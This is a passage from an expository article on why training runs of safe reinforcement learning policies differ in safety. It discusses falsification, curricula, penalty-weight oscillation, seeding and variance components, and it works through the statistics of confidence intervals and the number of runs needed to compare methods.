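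Each method produced ten policies, which were tested on 28,037 held-out scenarios from German motorways. The braking assistant collided in 4.59% of scenarios after ordinary training, in 2.70% after training in which a second learning program controlled the car in front, and in 0.015%, or about four collisions in the whole test set, after training with falsification. The cruise control's collision rates for the same three methods were 0.24%, 0.17% and zero.

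Falsification also reduced the variance across runs in the return and in the number of steps spent too close to the car in front. This fits the calculation above. But any method that brings violations close to zero leaves them little room to vary, and Wang and colleagues give collision rates only as averages. An average of 4.59% could come from ten runs at roughly that rate, or from nine runs without collisions and one at 46%. Only the second pattern would suggest that a few unlucky runs had missed something important.

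Müller and colleagues applied the idea to their ships, again with ten seeds per method. Every training round adds 16 scenarios to a pool of 1,024, and the oldest ones drop out. A search tries up to 320 variations of the other ship's movements to find one that provokes a violation, and the resulting scenario joins the pool even if the search fails. The pool here turns over completely every 64 rounds, so a hazard found early can disappear from it, and the last phase of training uses only recently added scenarios.

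They tried three search algorithms. On the random test scenarios, the results were:

| | Training on random scenarios | Training with falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance in all scenarios | 95.7% ± 1.0 | 96.3–96.6% ± 0.9–1.1 |
| Compliance where a rule applied | 78.3% ± 6.3 | 89.2–90.0% ± 1.8–3.9 |
| Episodes that reached the goal | 75.1% ± 2.0 | 44.3–46.7% ± 6.1–8.1 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across runs. Where a rule applied, falsification raised compliance and made the runs more alike. The improvement barely shows in the figures for all scenarios, for the reason given earlier. With falsification, the ships also reached their goals much less often, and their success rate varied more between runs.

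This is good evidence that training on discovered failures can reduce the differences in safety between runs. It doesn't show that the random-scenario runs differed because they drew different scenarios, since each had a huge number of encounters to learn from. Falsification may have worked by giving every run much more practice at the hardest moments, so that chance events elsewhere in training mattered less.

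### Adding conditions the policy has already handled

Feasibility-guided exploration, a method from So and colleagues, addresses a different problem. A generator can produce conditions in which no policy could stay safe, such as a car entering an extreme snowstorm at high speed, and a scheme that concentrates on failures could end up training the policy only on those. In a simulator without chance events, one safe episode proves that a condition is solvable, whereas a failed episode may only mean that the policy isn't good enough yet. The method therefore keeps a set of solved conditions and adds a condition once the policy has stayed safe in it.

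Training mainly on conditions that a policy already handles can keep a weak policy weak. It fails in most conditions, so the training set stays small and the policy gets little practice on harder ones. An early success or failure that depends on chance could therefore have lasting consequences.

To avoid this, the method takes only 10% of its practice from solved conditions, choosing ones in which the current policy is likely to fail. Another 2% comes straight from the generator, and the remaining 88% comes from conditions that a separate classifier has not yet labelled solvable. In one task, a one-legged robot has to avoid falling through a gap between two platforms. Once the robot had learned to stay safe on flat ground, the method shifted practice towards the gap until about a third of all starts were near it, and the robot learned to recover there. A competing method, which picks conditions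 on which several value estimates disagree, put fewer starts near the gap, and its policy did not learn to stay safe there. In a driving task, the same competitor took far fewer samples from a rare situation that requires overtaking, and its policy crashed there.

These comparisons between methods support part of the mechanism, namely that the amount of practice in a rare condition affects whether the policy becomes safe in it. It remains untested whether seeds of the same method differ in safety because they practised on different conditions or at different times. For each method, So and colleagues trained three seeds and show the quartiles across them. They give no safety rates for individual runs and do not relate a run's safety to when a condition entered its set.

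### An adaptive curriculum

An adaptive curriculum uses the policy's results to choose its next training environments. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, describe training as two linked updates. Write wₖ for the network's weights in round k, and pₖ for the probabilities with which the curriculum picks each environment. The current policy practises in environments drawn from pₖ and produces a batch of data Dₖ. Then

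wₖ₊₁ = U(wₖ; Dₖ)

pₖ₊₁ = C(pₖ, Hₖ₊₁)

where U is the learning algorithm, C is the curriculum rule, and Hₖ₊₁ is the training history, such as the returns or success rates so far. The weights depend on the environments, and the next environments depend on what the policy did with those weights. Under domain randomisation, by contrast, p stays the same throughout.

Some curricula favour environments of medium difficulty by giving each a weight of s(1 − s), where s is the policy's estimated success rate there. The weight is highest at 50% success and zero if the policy always or never succeeds. Suppose such a curriculum chooses between an ordinary level, with an estimated success rate of 50%, and a hazardous level. Several runs have equally good policies, each with a true success rate of 5% on the hazardous level, which the curriculum estimates from 20 episodes.

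- In 36% of runs, all 20 episodes fail. The estimate is 0%, and the hazardous level gets no practice in the next round.
- In 38% of runs, one episode succeeds. The estimate is 5%, and the hazardous level gets 16% of the practice.
- In 26% of runs, two or more episodes succeed, and for two the share is already 26%.

Equally good policies thus receive very different training because of chance results in 20 episodes. The runs that get some practice on the level will probably improve, which brings their success rate closer to 50% and increases the level's share of training again. The runs without practice may stay at zero success unless the curriculum tests the level again or skills from the ordinary level carry over. This is also why So and colleagues criticise this weighting, which ignores difficult but solvable conditions for as long as the policy never succeeds in them.

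Other rules would reduce the initial difference between runs. If each level is weighted by its failure rate, 1 − s, the hazardous level gets 67% of the practice after no successes, 66% after one and 64% after two. The runs get almost the same training, and those that did worse get slightly more practice on that level. The drawback is that this rule also keeps assigning practice to levels that are impossible to solve. An adaptive curriculum can therefore widen or narrow the differences between runs, depending on its rule.

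Obando-Ceron and colleagues observed a related pattern in Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics puzzles. They studied a curriculum that replays levels on which the policy's returns exceed its own predictions. In the most complex puzzles, the curriculum kept prioritising levels that the policy rarely solved and seemed to learn little from. They suggest that the network itself had become worse at learning, and they improved performance by stabilising it without changing the curriculum rule.

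According to the paper, the same curriculum rule can give different learners different training environments, and this follows directly from the equations. The paper's experiments combine five seeds per method and measure only solved puzzles and returns, so they do not test the prediction that early luck in a curriculum leads to lasting differences in safety.

### Experiments that redraw the environments on purpose

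A more direct test is to change the draw of environments deliberately. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) compares a designed sequence of six training environments with 30 random sequences of the same length. With a short training budget, the random sequences led to success 10% of the time. Putting random sequences in order of complexity raised this to 13%. A longer budget raised the average for the random sequences to 63%, but runs still differed widely. The designed sequence reached 100% with every budget.

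All the sequences had six environments, so the number of environments can't explain the gap. Sorting helped little, which suggests that the choice of environments mattered more than their order. However, the designed sequence may also have had better-sized steps between environments. The experiment measured task success, not safety, and other random factors in training varied along with the random sequences.

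The closest test of how exposure to different dangers affects a policy comes from offline learning. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) trains policies on fixed records that include only a randomly selected tenth of the available unsafe data, and compares results across three selections made with different seeds. An existing method, FISOR, was noticeably sensitive to which unsafe examples it received, but the paper's own method, PROCO, was not. This is probably because PROCO generates many more unsafe examples from a learned model and depends less on the original few.

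Different selections changed safety somewhat on individual tasks but left the average over all tasks about the same. However, the test compared only three selections, and offline training lacks the feedback that could enlarge the same initial difference in a growing set or an adaptive curriculum.

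## What else makes runs differ, and how can the causes be told apart?

Runs can differ a great deal even when they all train in the same environment. Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, trained policies to walk to any given square of an empty eight-by-eight grid, with a reward only on arrival. Twenty runs had the same grid, learning rule and method of sampling starts and goals. The finished policies reached the goal in between 26% and 67% of the possible combinations of start and goal, with a mean of 44%. Dash tested every combination with exploration switched off, so luck in testing can't explain the range. These figures measure success rather than safety.

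The grid also shows how a small difference between policies can have large effects. A policy can only enter a goal from a neighbouring square, and a goal in the corner has two neighbours. If the policy steps somewhere else from both, it fails from all 63 starting squares. Dash found that counting the neighbouring squares from which a policy enters the goal was enough to predict most failures. Of the goals that a policy entered from at most half of the neighbouring squares, 92% had low success rates, and these made up 93% of all goals with low success rates.

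### Equally good policies that behave differently

Training can also produce policies that are equally good at the task but not equally safe. Suppose a robot can pass a table on the left or on the right, and both routes earn the same reward. Chance in training decides which route a run learns. If the floor on the left is sometimes wet when the robot is put to use, the runs that learned to go left are less safe, but their training returns don't show it.

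This is an example of *underspecification*, which means that several solutions do equally well in training and ordinary testing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to detect it in models that make predictions. The experimenter trains several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the seed, and that do equally well on ordinary test data. The experimenter then runs stress tests on them, each checking one practical requirement. If the models' scores on a test differ widely, training did not determine whether a model would meet that requirement. If all the scores drop by a similar amount, the more likely cause is that conditions in the stress test differ from those in training. The simulated boats described earlier fit the first pattern, since their returns were similar but their violations of a steering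 rule differed.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define a measure of how differently runs behave:

V = E[D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s))]

Here πᵢ and πⱼ are policies from two runs of the same configuration, D measures how far apart their action probabilities are in state s, and the average is taken over pairs of runs and the states such policies visit. V can be large even if all runs have the same return.

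Runs differ partly because of how policies turn estimates into actions. Many policies choose an action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated return after that action and α is a setting called the temperature. Suppose one run estimates 10.1 for going left and 10.0 for going right, and another run estimates the reverse. At a temperature of 1, the first run's robot goes left 52.5% of the time and the second's 47.5%. At a temperature of 0.02, the figures are 99% and 1%, so the robots nearly always go opposite ways, even though the estimates differ by only 1% and both choices give nearly the same return.

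### Few examples of danger

Training is especially likely to leave safety undetermined because unsafe events are often rare. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) describes a network that estimates how dangerous an action is, and notes that the network has to train on unsafe actions before it can help a policy avoid them. As with rare environments, the number of these examples varies by chance. If a type of accident occurs in one episode out of 1,000, about 96% of runs with 10,000 episodes include between 4 and 16 accidents, even if they all train on the same maps.

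The policy also learns little from each accident. In driving simulators, as Tetteh and Fleming point out, the cost usually appears only at the moment of collision, so the algorithm has to work out which earlier actions led to it. As the policy becomes safer, it has fewer accidents to learn from.

### A penalty weight that swings

Algorithms with an adjustable penalty weight λ have a further source of variation. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule for updating it:

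λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − d))

where Cₖ is the mean episode cost in round k, d is the budget and η is a step size. The weight is in effect a running total of past excess cost, so it reacts late. It keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the budget, and is at its highest when the cost has just come down to d. The cost therefore continues to fall. The weight then shrinks, but it is at its lowest when the cost has climbed back to d, so the cost overshoots again. According to *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020), such swings are inherent to this kind of learning, and *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as a widely recognised problem.

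The safety of the final policy then depends on when training stops. If the mean cost followed a regular wave between 15 and 35, around a budget of 25, a policy saved at a random moment would be over budget half of the time. If many runs had this wave with different timing, their final costs would have a standard deviation of about 7, although no run would be safer than another over a full cycle.

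Real training is less regular, and a policy can violate the constraint for much of it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PPO-Lagrangian's violation rate during training was 68% on a task where a simulated car pushes an object and 81% on one where a racing car drives to goals. The standard deviation was 19 percentage points on both tasks.

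When cost is measured can also change the result of a comparison. On the hardest FormulaOne level, Tetteh and Fleming compared the costs of five runs that used their image-based bonus with those of three runs that used a different signal. The gap in mean cost was similar in the last stretch of training (23.3) and over the last ten stretches (24.2), but a t-test gave p = 0.13 for the last stretch and p = 0.034 for the last ten, presumably because averaging smoothed out some of the fluctuations.

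Averaging each run's cost over time doesn't remove all the differences between runs. Spoor and colleagues trained ten runs per setting and averaged the cost over the last 5% of training. For a simulated runner with a speed limit and a budget of 25, PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 22.3 with a standard deviation of 15.1. If all ten runs had stayed within the budget, the standard deviation could not have been much above 8, so at least one run exceeded it. On PointGoal1, with the same budget, the mean cost was 25.5 and the standard deviation was only 0.6.

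### Small differences close to the budget

The PointGoal1 runs had nearly identical costs, but a few may have been just under the budget and the others just over it. Counting how many runs stayed under the budget would then make the runs look more different than they are.

The violation rate of a single policy can exaggerate small differences in the same way. Suppose episode costs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, and the budget is 25. If the mean cost is 24, the budget is half a standard deviation above the mean, so 31% of episodes exceed it. If the mean cost is 26, 69% of episodes exceed the budget.

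| Mean episode cost | Violation rate, standard deviation 2 | Violation rate, standard deviation 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.6% | 27% |
| 24 | 31% | 45% |
| 26 | 69% | 55% |
| 30 | 99.4% | 73% |

Raising the mean from 24 to 26 thus adds 38 percentage points to the violation rate when episodes are much alike, but only 10 when they vary more. The same increase matters little far from the budget; with a standard deviation of 2, raising the mean from 18 to 20 adds less than one point.

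Algorithms that hold the mean cost near the budget keep policies in the range where small differences in cost change the violation rate most. The effect is weaker if a few episodes have very high costs, as with the PointGoal1 policies described at the start. An experimenter who finds a large gap in violation rates can compare the distributions of episode costs to see whether the policies behave very differently.

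### Why the same seed can give another policy

Even runs with the same seed can diverge, as the repeated driving runs did. One possible reason is that computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can change the total. In the usual double-precision format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. The discrepancies are usually tiny, but they can grow during training in the way described at the start.

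Parallel simulators can have a similar effect if they deliver episodes in a different order from run to run. If a simulator ignores the seed, the runs differ from the first episode onward.

### Giving each source its own generator

To find out which of these causes matters, an experimenter has to change one and hold the others fixed. This is difficult if the whole program draws from a single random-number generator, because one extra random action uses up a number and changes every later map. An experimenter who means to change only the initial weights may therefore change the maps too.

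*Driver Dojo* (Rietsch, Huang and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem for a driving simulator. The environment seed starts a master generator, which is used only to supply two new seeds at every reset, one for drawing the map and one for the traffic. The hundredth episode therefore has the same map and traffic set-up no matter what the policy did in the first 99. The experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues described at the start used separate generators for the learner's own sources of randomness too.

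Details of the seeding can still confound an experiment. Driver Dojo lets users limit the number of maps and traffic situations, but the seeds depend on both limits. An experimenter who keeps 100 maps but goes from one traffic situation per map to two, intending to change only the traffic, therefore gets different maps as well.

An adaptive curriculum needs another solution, because its choice of environments depends on the policy. The experimenter can record the sequence of environments from one run and train other runs on the same sequence with different initial weights.

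### Crossing three environment draws with eight seeds

Changing one source at a time shows whether it can affect the results, but not how it combines with others. A *crossed design* trains a policy for every combination. For example, an experimenter could draw three sets of training environments and choose eight weight seeds, which here also control exploration and minibatch order. This takes 24 runs. All the policies then face the same test episodes, and the violation rate with environment draw i and weight seed j is

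yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the overall mean. The variances of the other three terms are the *variance components*:

- The variance of a is the effect of the environment draw. It is large if some sets of environments lead to safer policies with most weight seeds.
- The variance of b is the effect of the weight seed. It is large if some seeds lead to safer policies with most sets of environments.
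- The variance of e is everything else. It includes particular combinations that work well or badly, randomness that no seed controls, and sampling error in the test.

The experimenter can calculate the sampling error from the number of test episodes. To separate the other two parts of e, the experimenter must train some of the 24 combinations again with every seed unchanged. Differences between these repeats can only come from uncontrolled randomness and testing.

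Suppose the average violation rates for the three environment draws are 6%, 10% and 17%, which gives a variance of 31 squared percentage points. Suppose also that the averages for the eight weight seeds have a variance of 7, and that e has a variance of 16. Part of the variance in each set of averages comes from e and has to be subtracted. Each draw's average covers eight runs, which leaves 31 − 16/8 = 29 for the environment draw. Each seed's average covers three runs, which leaves 7 − 16/3 = 1.7 for the weight seed. The environment draw then accounts for 62% of the total variance, the weight seed for 4% and e for 34%.

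But three environment draws are too few to estimate a variance precisely. The three averages have a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and even if the underlying distribution is normal, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from about 3 to 35 points. Eight environment draws with three weight seeds each would also take 24 runs, and would narrow the interval for the same standard deviation to about 4 to 11 points. The design with three environment draws and eight weight seeds therefore measures the effect of the weight seed better than the effect of the environments.

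### A crossed experiment with a computer-use agent

Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, studied a model that operates websites by looking at screenshots and choosing what to click or type. The model made a typical mistake on each task, such as continuing after it had placed the right order, which could lead to a second, unwanted one. Sahu and Pandey trained it to correct these mistakes, once for each combination of three separately collected batches of data and eight training seeds, and measured how often it took the corrective action on new screens that called for it.

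These are the shares of variance implied by the standard deviations they report:

| Correction | Mean score | Data draw | Training seed | Choice of test screens | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after ordering | 79% | 16% | 8% | 23% | 53% |
| Click the right form field | 72% | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click a search filter | 29% | 48% | 10% | 7% | 34% |

The training seed accounts for at most about a tenth of the variance on each task. The data draw matters most on the hardest task. Testing the same policy twice on the same screens gave the same score, so the testing procedure added practically no variation.

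The training seed's small share is only weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general. On two of the tasks, the training method combined a reward with imitation of corrections supplied by a second model, and on the form-field task it used imitation alone. When Sahu and Pandey tried the two parts separately on the stopping task, imitation alone reached 100% and the reward alone 0%. The data also came from the model as it was before training, so the seed could not affect which data a run collected, and all runs started from the same pretrained model. Training runs for a robot controller that starts from random weights and gathers its own experience have much more opportunity to diverge.

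Sahu and Pandey attribute the remainder to uncontrolled randomness in training, but for the three-by-eight design they describe repeated tests, not repeated training. Some of the remainder could therefore come from particular combinations of data and seed. In a separate experiment on the search-filter task, they trained the same configuration twice and got scores of 5% and 86%.

How an experimenter makes the draws also affects the result. When Sahu and Pandey took several subsets of one batch instead of collecting separate batches, the standard deviation on the search-filter task fell from 0.36 to 0.18. None of the 24 runs with subsets scored below 10%, whereas three of the ten runs with separate batches did. Drawing several training sets from one small pool of maps would probably hide differences between runs in the same way.

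Variance components also don't show the shape of the distribution. The scores of ten runs on the search-filter task seemed to form two groups, one near 9% and the other near 80%, though ten runs are too few to be sure. Scores spread evenly around the mean could have the same variance, but a developer would need to respond to them differently.

### Two stages of training with separate seeds

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, varied the seeds of two successive training stages. In the first, a safety policy learned in simulation to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart. In the second, another policy learned to move the cart to different positions, and the safety policy took control whenever the estimated risk was too high. They trained four safety policies with different seeds and used each in three second-stage runs.

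With one safety policy, all three runs completed 500,000 steps without dropping the pole or leaving the track. The worst safety policy led to more than 25 such mistakes. A similar experiment with a simulated drone used three seeds for each stage and produced between zero and seven mistakes per run.

Most of the difference on the cart task therefore seems to arise in the first stage, although Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues did not estimate variance components. Their analysis of the failures also supports this, since every mistake on the cart task happened after the safety policy had taken control. The networks' risk estimates typically differed widely just before a failure, which suggests that the safety policy had received little training in those situations.

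The experiment counted mistakes during the second stage of training, not violations by the finished policy. The first-stage seed also changed several things at once, including the initial weights and the situations in which the safety policy was trained. The experiment can therefore identify the stage in which the runs diverged, but not which source of randomness within that stage caused it.

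## How much can three, five or twenty runs show?

Most of the studies described so far trained three to ten runs per method. An average over so few runs depends on which runs the experimenter happened to get and which episodes they happened to be tested on. A two-level model separates these two effects of chance.

Suppose run i produces a policy with a true violation rate pᵢ. These rates vary around a mean μ with a between-run variance τ². The experimenter can't observe pᵢ directly, only the share of violations in m test episodes. With n runs, the variance of the overall average is

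Var = τ²/n + E[p(1 − p)]/(nm)

The τ² term comes from real differences between policies, and the rest comes from limited testing. More test episodes per run reduce only the noise from testing, while more runs reduce both.

Suppose the mean rate μ is 20%, the between-run standard deviation τ is 10 percentage points, and there are five runs with 100 test episodes each. Then E[p(1 − p)] = μ(1 − μ) − τ² = 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, and the variance of the estimated mean is 0.01/5 + 0.15/500 = 0.0023. The standard error is √0.0023, or 4.8 percentage points. Treating the 500 episodes as independent would give √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points.

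| Runs | Test episodes per run | Test episodes in total | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.4 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.8 points |

Testing the same five runs on a hundred times as many episodes barely reduces the error, whereas spreading the original 500 episodes over twenty runs instead of five cuts it by 40%. The figure of 1.8 points would be correct only if every episode came from a different run. Under these assumptions, five runs can never give more information than 80 independent episodes, however long the experimenter tests them.

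Training extra runs takes more compute than testing existing ones, but the difference is sometimes smaller than expected. In Tetteh and Fleming's driving experiments, a run takes a million training steps and a test episode takes up to 1,000. Testing five policies for 10,000 episodes each could take up to 50 million steps, while training fifteen more policies would take 15 million.

A between-run standard deviation of 10 points is realistic for that simulator. On the hard level, the baseline runs had a standard deviation of 12 points, which falls to about 10 after removing the variance due to testing. The standard error of the average catastrophe rate over the ten runs is 3.8 points. Unlimited testing of the same ten policies would lower it to 3.2, and adding ten more runs tested in the same way would lower it to 2.7.

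### When all runs face the same test maps

The formula assumes that each policy gets its own random test episodes. If all policies face the same set of maps, an unusually easy set lowers every violation rate, and training more runs doesn't correct that bias.

Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how much the choice of maps matters in a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a red ball that is often out of view. The study trained two kinds of neural network, one with a memory and one without, on the same 30 seeds. It tested every policy on 64 maps and then repeated the tests three times with new random numbers. With n runs, k maps and r tests per map, the variance of the average is

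Var = σ²(seed)/n + σ²(seed × map)/(nk) + σ²(noise)/(nkr) + σ²(map)/k

where σ²(seed × map) reflects that different policies struggle on different maps. Only σ²(map)/k does not contain n. For the network without memory, the published variances imply that this term alone leaves an uncertainty of about ±7 points in the success rate on new maps. No number of runs would reduce it, but more test maps would. The term matters less when the aim is to compare two methods on the same maps, because an easy set helps both.

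### How wide are the confidence intervals?

An experimenter has to estimate the variation between runs from the same few runs. The usual interval for the mean, which Patterson and colleagues describe as a reasonable choice when results are roughly bell-shaped, is

mean ± t × s/√n

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs and 2.09 for twenty. It is larger for small samples because a few runs can be similar by chance, making s too small. The intervals below use the standard deviation one would expect in the example with 100 test episodes per run, 10.7 points.

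| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval | Interval for a mean of 20% and s = 10.7 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 s | −7% to 47% |
| 5 | 1.24 s | 7% to 33% |
| 10 | 0.72 s | 12% to 28% |
| 20 | 0.47 s | 15% to 25% |

Three runs rule out almost no rates, and the interval includes negative ones, which are impossible. Five runs are enough to distinguish a rate of 20% from one of 40%, but not from one of 10%.

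Many papers use a *bootstrap* instead. The computer draws n runs from the n observed ones, with repetition allowed, and averages them. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of these averages. The method doesn't assume the results follow a bell curve, but it treats the observed runs as if they were all the runs that could occur.

With three runs, the 95% interval from a percentile bootstrap always extends from the lowest result to the highest. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of three copies of the lowest result, and the same share consists of three copies of the highest. Both shares exceed the 2.5% that the method cuts off at each end. The interval therefore misses the true mean whenever all three runs fall on the same side of it. If results are symmetric around the mean, this happens 25% of the time, so the "95% interval" has only a 75% chance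 of containing the mean. With five runs from a bell-shaped distribution, the chance is still only about 85%.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on bootstraps. Patterson and colleagues recommend them as the default for most comparisons, provided the experimenter looks at the distribution of results. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them often more robust than t-intervals. But Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, advise against bootstrap tests with fewer than 50 runs, and *Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking, notes that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow.

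The disagreement is partly about different uses. The textbook recommends bootstraps especially for scores that combine many tasks, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) resamples the runs within each task for such scores. Five runs on each of 50 tasks give 250 runs, a much better basis for resampling. The warning from Colas and colleagues applies to a violation rate on one task with three to five runs.

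### Intervals that miss the bad runs

Neither method works well when runs fall into two groups. Suppose 90% of runs have a violation rate of about 5% and the other 10% have a rate of about 60%, so the true mean is 10.5%. In 59% of experiments with five runs, all five come from the first group, and both methods give a narrow interval around 5% that excludes the true mean. Resampling those five runs cannot produce a rate near 60%, and the t-interval is narrow because their standard deviation, s, is small.

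If one of the five runs is bad, the average is 16%. The t-interval then extends from −15% to 47%, and the bootstrap interval from 5% to 38%. A single run therefore determines whether the experimenter gets a precise but wrong answer or a very vague one.

Patterson and colleagues trained deep Q-networks on PuddleWorld, a simple navigation task. About 5% of these runs have very low returns. They took ten runs, all of which happened to be good, and calculated intervals by several methods. Four of the intervals missed the true mean, as estimated from 250 runs. Ten runs will all be good about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

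One interval did contain the mean, but it covered most of the possible range. It came from a method that makes almost no assumptions about the distribution. With this method, Patterson and colleagues needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference between two algorithms, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

Patterson and colleagues report that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this example. But 20 runs can't be relied on, because 36% of experiments with that many would include no bad run, as would 21% of experiments with 30. They also warn that 30 runs can be too few if results are very skewed, and that five are almost never enough for strong claims.

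### How many runs does it take to find a bad one?

For safety, it is often more useful to estimate the share of bad runs directly. The experimenter first decides what counts as bad, for example a violation rate above 30%. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes this approach, reporting the percentage of seeds whose violation probability, averaged over the second half of training, stays within the permitted limit.

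If a share q of runs is bad, the probability that n runs include at least one bad run is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 10%, five runs include a bad one only 41% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. With q = 1%, it takes 299 runs.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the share of bad runs when none appear. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 for q gives the largest share that would still produce n good runs in a row 5% of the time. For n = 5, this is 45%. A developer whose five runs were all safe therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that more than four in ten runs of that configuration would be unsafe.

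| Runs | Chance of seeing a bad run if 10% are bad | 95% upper bound on the share of bad runs if none appears | Chance that the next run falls outside the range so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 41% | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 18% |
| 20 | 88% | 14% | 9.5% |
| 29 | 95% | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Larger experiments also leave some doubt. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains 50 seeds of each variant of its method and calculates an interval for the probability that a new seed learns the task. Even when all 50 succeed, the interval starts at 92.9%. (The paper uses a two-sided interval, so its bound is slightly more cautious than the ones in the table.)

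The last column of the table follows from symmetry. If runs are independent and never tie, then after n runs the next one is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, whatever the distribution of results. The probability that it is the new best or the new worst is therefore 2/(n + 1). After five runs, there is a one in six chance that the next is worse than all of them.

This rule doesn't predict how far outside the range the next run will fall. On the medium driving level, one baseline run had a far lower cost than the other four. An experimenter who knew only the four similar runs should have expected a 40% chance that a fifth would fall outside their range, but could not have foreseen such a large gap.

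The worst of n runs is a weak guide to how bad runs can get. With 29 runs, the experimenter can be 95% confident that at least 90% of all possible runs are no worse than the worst one observed. It takes 46 runs to be equally confident that at least 90% fall between the best and the worst observed. With five runs, the same confidence applies only to the claim that at least 34% fall in that range. Patterson and colleagues call such a range a tolerance interval, and recommend it to readers who care about how individual policies behave and not just about the average.

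All this assumes that the experimenter can tell which runs are bad. Twenty runs with 25 test episodes each give a good estimate of the mean violation rate, but the rates for individual runs are noisy. A policy with a true violation rate of 20% violates the safety constraint in ten or more of 25 episodes about 1.7% of the time. With twenty such policies, there is a 30% chance that at least one has an observed rate of 40% or higher. Retesting apparently unsafe policies on new episodes solves this and takes little compute, because it requires no further training.

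Reveron-Fonseca found that noise from testing can dominate a yes-or-no verdict. The study counted a task as learned when the success rate passed a threshold in two consecutive tests during training. Repeating the tests with new random numbers changed the verdict for 8 of the 30 runs with memory, and testing accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdict. Using three tests instead of one would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learned the task from 93 to 46.

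Additional runs are unnecessary if the only question is how one finished policy behaves. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, likewise accepts a single seed for some measurements of a finished system, but not for claims about the effect or stability of training.

### Comparing two methods

To claim that one training method is safer than another, an experimenter needs enough runs of both. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how to choose the number. They recommend Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to vary by different amounts. For N runs per method, the test divides the difference between the two averages by its standard error:

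t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/N)

The difference counts as significant if t exceeds a critical value t_α. This value comes from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are

ν = (N − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)² / (s₁⁴ + s₂⁴)

If the true difference is δ, the probability of missing it is approximately

β = F(t_α − δ/√((s₁² + s₂²)/N))

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the same t-distribution. The chance of detecting the difference, 1 − β, is the *power* of the experiment. Researchers commonly aim for 80%.

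Colas and colleagues applied this to two versions of an algorithm for the two-legged runner HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each gave average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. If the true difference is as large as the one observed, a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction, has a 51% chance of missing it with five runs per version and a 19% chance with ten. For a two-sided test, the formula gives about 68% and 31%. When they trained ten runs of each version, the difference was significant.

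Solving for N gives a convenient approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power:

N ≈ 7.85 × (σ₁² + σ₂²)/δ²

In the example with a standard deviation of 10.7 points for each method, detecting a true difference of 20 points takes about 5 runs per method, detecting 10 points takes 19, and detecting 5 points takes 73. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs needed. When that number is very small, the approximation underestimates it by one or two runs.

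In their 2019 guide, Colas and colleagues simulated the test 10,000 times for each combination of sample size and true difference. With bell-shaped results, it detected the difference this often:

| Runs per method | Difference of half a standard deviation | One standard deviation | Two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | over 99% |

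An experiment with three runs per method will therefore miss even a very large improvement more often than not.

In the main driving comparison, which had ten runs per method, the image-based bonus lowered the hard-level catastrophe rate by 12.2 points, about one standard deviation. If the true effect is that large, the experiment had only about a 55% chance of detecting it.

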